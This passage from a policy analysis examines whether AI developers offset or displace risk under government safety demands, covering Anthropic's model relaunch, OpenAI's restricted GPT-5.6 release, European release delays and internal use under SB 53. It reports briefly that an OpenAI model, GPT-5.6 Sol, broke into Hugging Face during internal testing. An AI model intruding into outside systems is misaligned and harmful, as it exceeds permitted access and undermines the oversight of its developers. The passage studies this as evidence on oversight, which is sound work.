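| | First launch | Relaunch |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the condition | Anthropic | The US government |
| What Anthropic added | Filters on cybersecurity and biology | Further safeguards and limits |
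| What it did once the condition was met | Released the model | Restored access the next day |
| Public exposure compared with before | New model available | Same model, with more protection |

Anthropic moved quickly both times once the safeguards were good enough. But the last row matters for measuring offsetting. Compared with leaving Fable 5 on the market with its old filters, the relaunch with new safeguards reduced the risk, and Anthropic didn't visibly offset them. If the model would otherwise have stayed off the market indefinitely, the new safeguards made an extra risk possible, and the offset rate is undefined. The first comparison is the right one for judging the government's intervention as a whole, because Fable 5 would have stayed on the market without the order.

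One company and one model can't show whether requiring a safety measure changes how much developers offset it. The government controlled the date of the relaunch, and Anthropic's customers were waiting for a product they had already used. Any offsetting might also appear later, if the new safeguards led Anthropic to release its next model sooner.

Anthropic didn't become visibly less cooperative after being compelled, as it might have if it resented being controlled. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's plans to work more closely with the government on pre-release testing, information sharing and research. Anthropic was also developing a shared way to judge the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. This doesn't necessarily mean that it welcomed the order, since it had just lost its best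 models for 19 days and had a strong reason to avoid another one.

That month Anthropic also proposed binding rules for its own business. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the proposal would require developers to test their models and publish summaries of the results. Anthropic also argues that Congress shouldn't override state laws unless it passes a regime at least as strong as the strongest measures Anthropic suggests. A company that had dropped its pledge just to escape constraints probably wouldn't ask for governments to have the power to block its releases, although it could ask with little risk if it thought Congress wouldn't agree.

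### GPT-5.6 and a request that was hard to refuse

While Anthropic's models were offline, the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports the request, the first of its kind by a US government before a launch. OpenAI agreed. According to Quartz (2026), the model would go first to 20 partners, and the government would approve each customer's access.

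OpenAI described the limited release as voluntary (Fortune, 2026), and no law compelled it, so it meets the definition of a chosen measure. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a rival to withdraw two models, so it could guess what might happen if it refused. In such cases, asking what a developer expects to lose by refusing is more useful than asking whether the measure was required or chosen.

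In a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI called the limited release the strongest path to wider availability within weeks, but said the process shouldn't become "the long-term default". Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off* quotes OpenAI describing the model's safeguards as its most robust to date. As with Fable 5, the developer accepted a restriction to release the model more widely later. The restriction might only delay the risk, unless the government or OpenAI finds and fixes a problem in the meantime.

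A few weeks later, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was part of that release, was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face. The government had restricted who outside OpenAI could use the model, but OpenAI could still run it internally without its filters. This would be displacement if the limited release had led OpenAI to do riskier work inside the company. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that, and the model it was testing alongside GPT-5.6 Sol was more capable and hadn't been released at all.

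### Releases in Europe

Developers could also respond to a law by delaying or withholding models where it applies. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

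The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each of the 68 cases. They attributed 56 mainly to regulation, but usually to data protection law, particularly as it applies to training on personal data. They found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had caused any delay. Developers therefore probably weren't withholding models from Europe to avoid safety duties, though companies don't always give their real reasons.

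The timing supports the same conclusion. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies didn't delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or the UK. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had begun in August 2025, so developers that wanted to avoid them already had a reason to withhold more models. The largest interruption to European access came in June from the American export controls, which were unrelated to EU law.

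The study provides no evidence of displacement during the AI Act's first ten months, but it can't show how developers behave under enforcement because its data end before the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. A company might comply cheaply with a duty nobody can enforce, then avoid the market once penalties are possible.

Once later releases are available, comparing the EU with the UK could help show whether safety rules or data protection laws are causing delays. The two have broadly similar data protection laws, but only the EU has the AI Act. If delays rose in the EU after August 2026 and stayed low in the UK, safety rules would be a more likely cause than data protection. Researchers would still have to allow for the EU's stricter enforcement of data protection, which seems to explain much of the earlier gap between the two.

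### Moving risk inside the company

Displacement would be easiest, and hardest to detect, in internal use, because SB 53 requires a public report only when a model is released. OpenAI's legal framework covers released models, but it covers internal ones only "in some cases", when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

Developers' disclosures so far give mixed evidence on whether they are shifting risk from public release to internal use. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, which is the opposite of such a shift. At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. If its staff keep using such models during the pause, a larger share of the risk will be internal, but the company chose the pause and no disclosure law caused it. Several companies have also offered powerful models only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos. They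 cite security, and a limited release can reduce total risk even though fewer outsiders see the model.

None of this shows displacement caused by SB 53. Detecting it would require knowing how much developers used their unreleased models before and after January 2026, and how long they kept each one before releasing it. California's Office of Emergency Services receives regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but these began with the law, so they don't cover the period before it. New York's duties start in January 2027, when the same developers will already have been reporting to California for a year.
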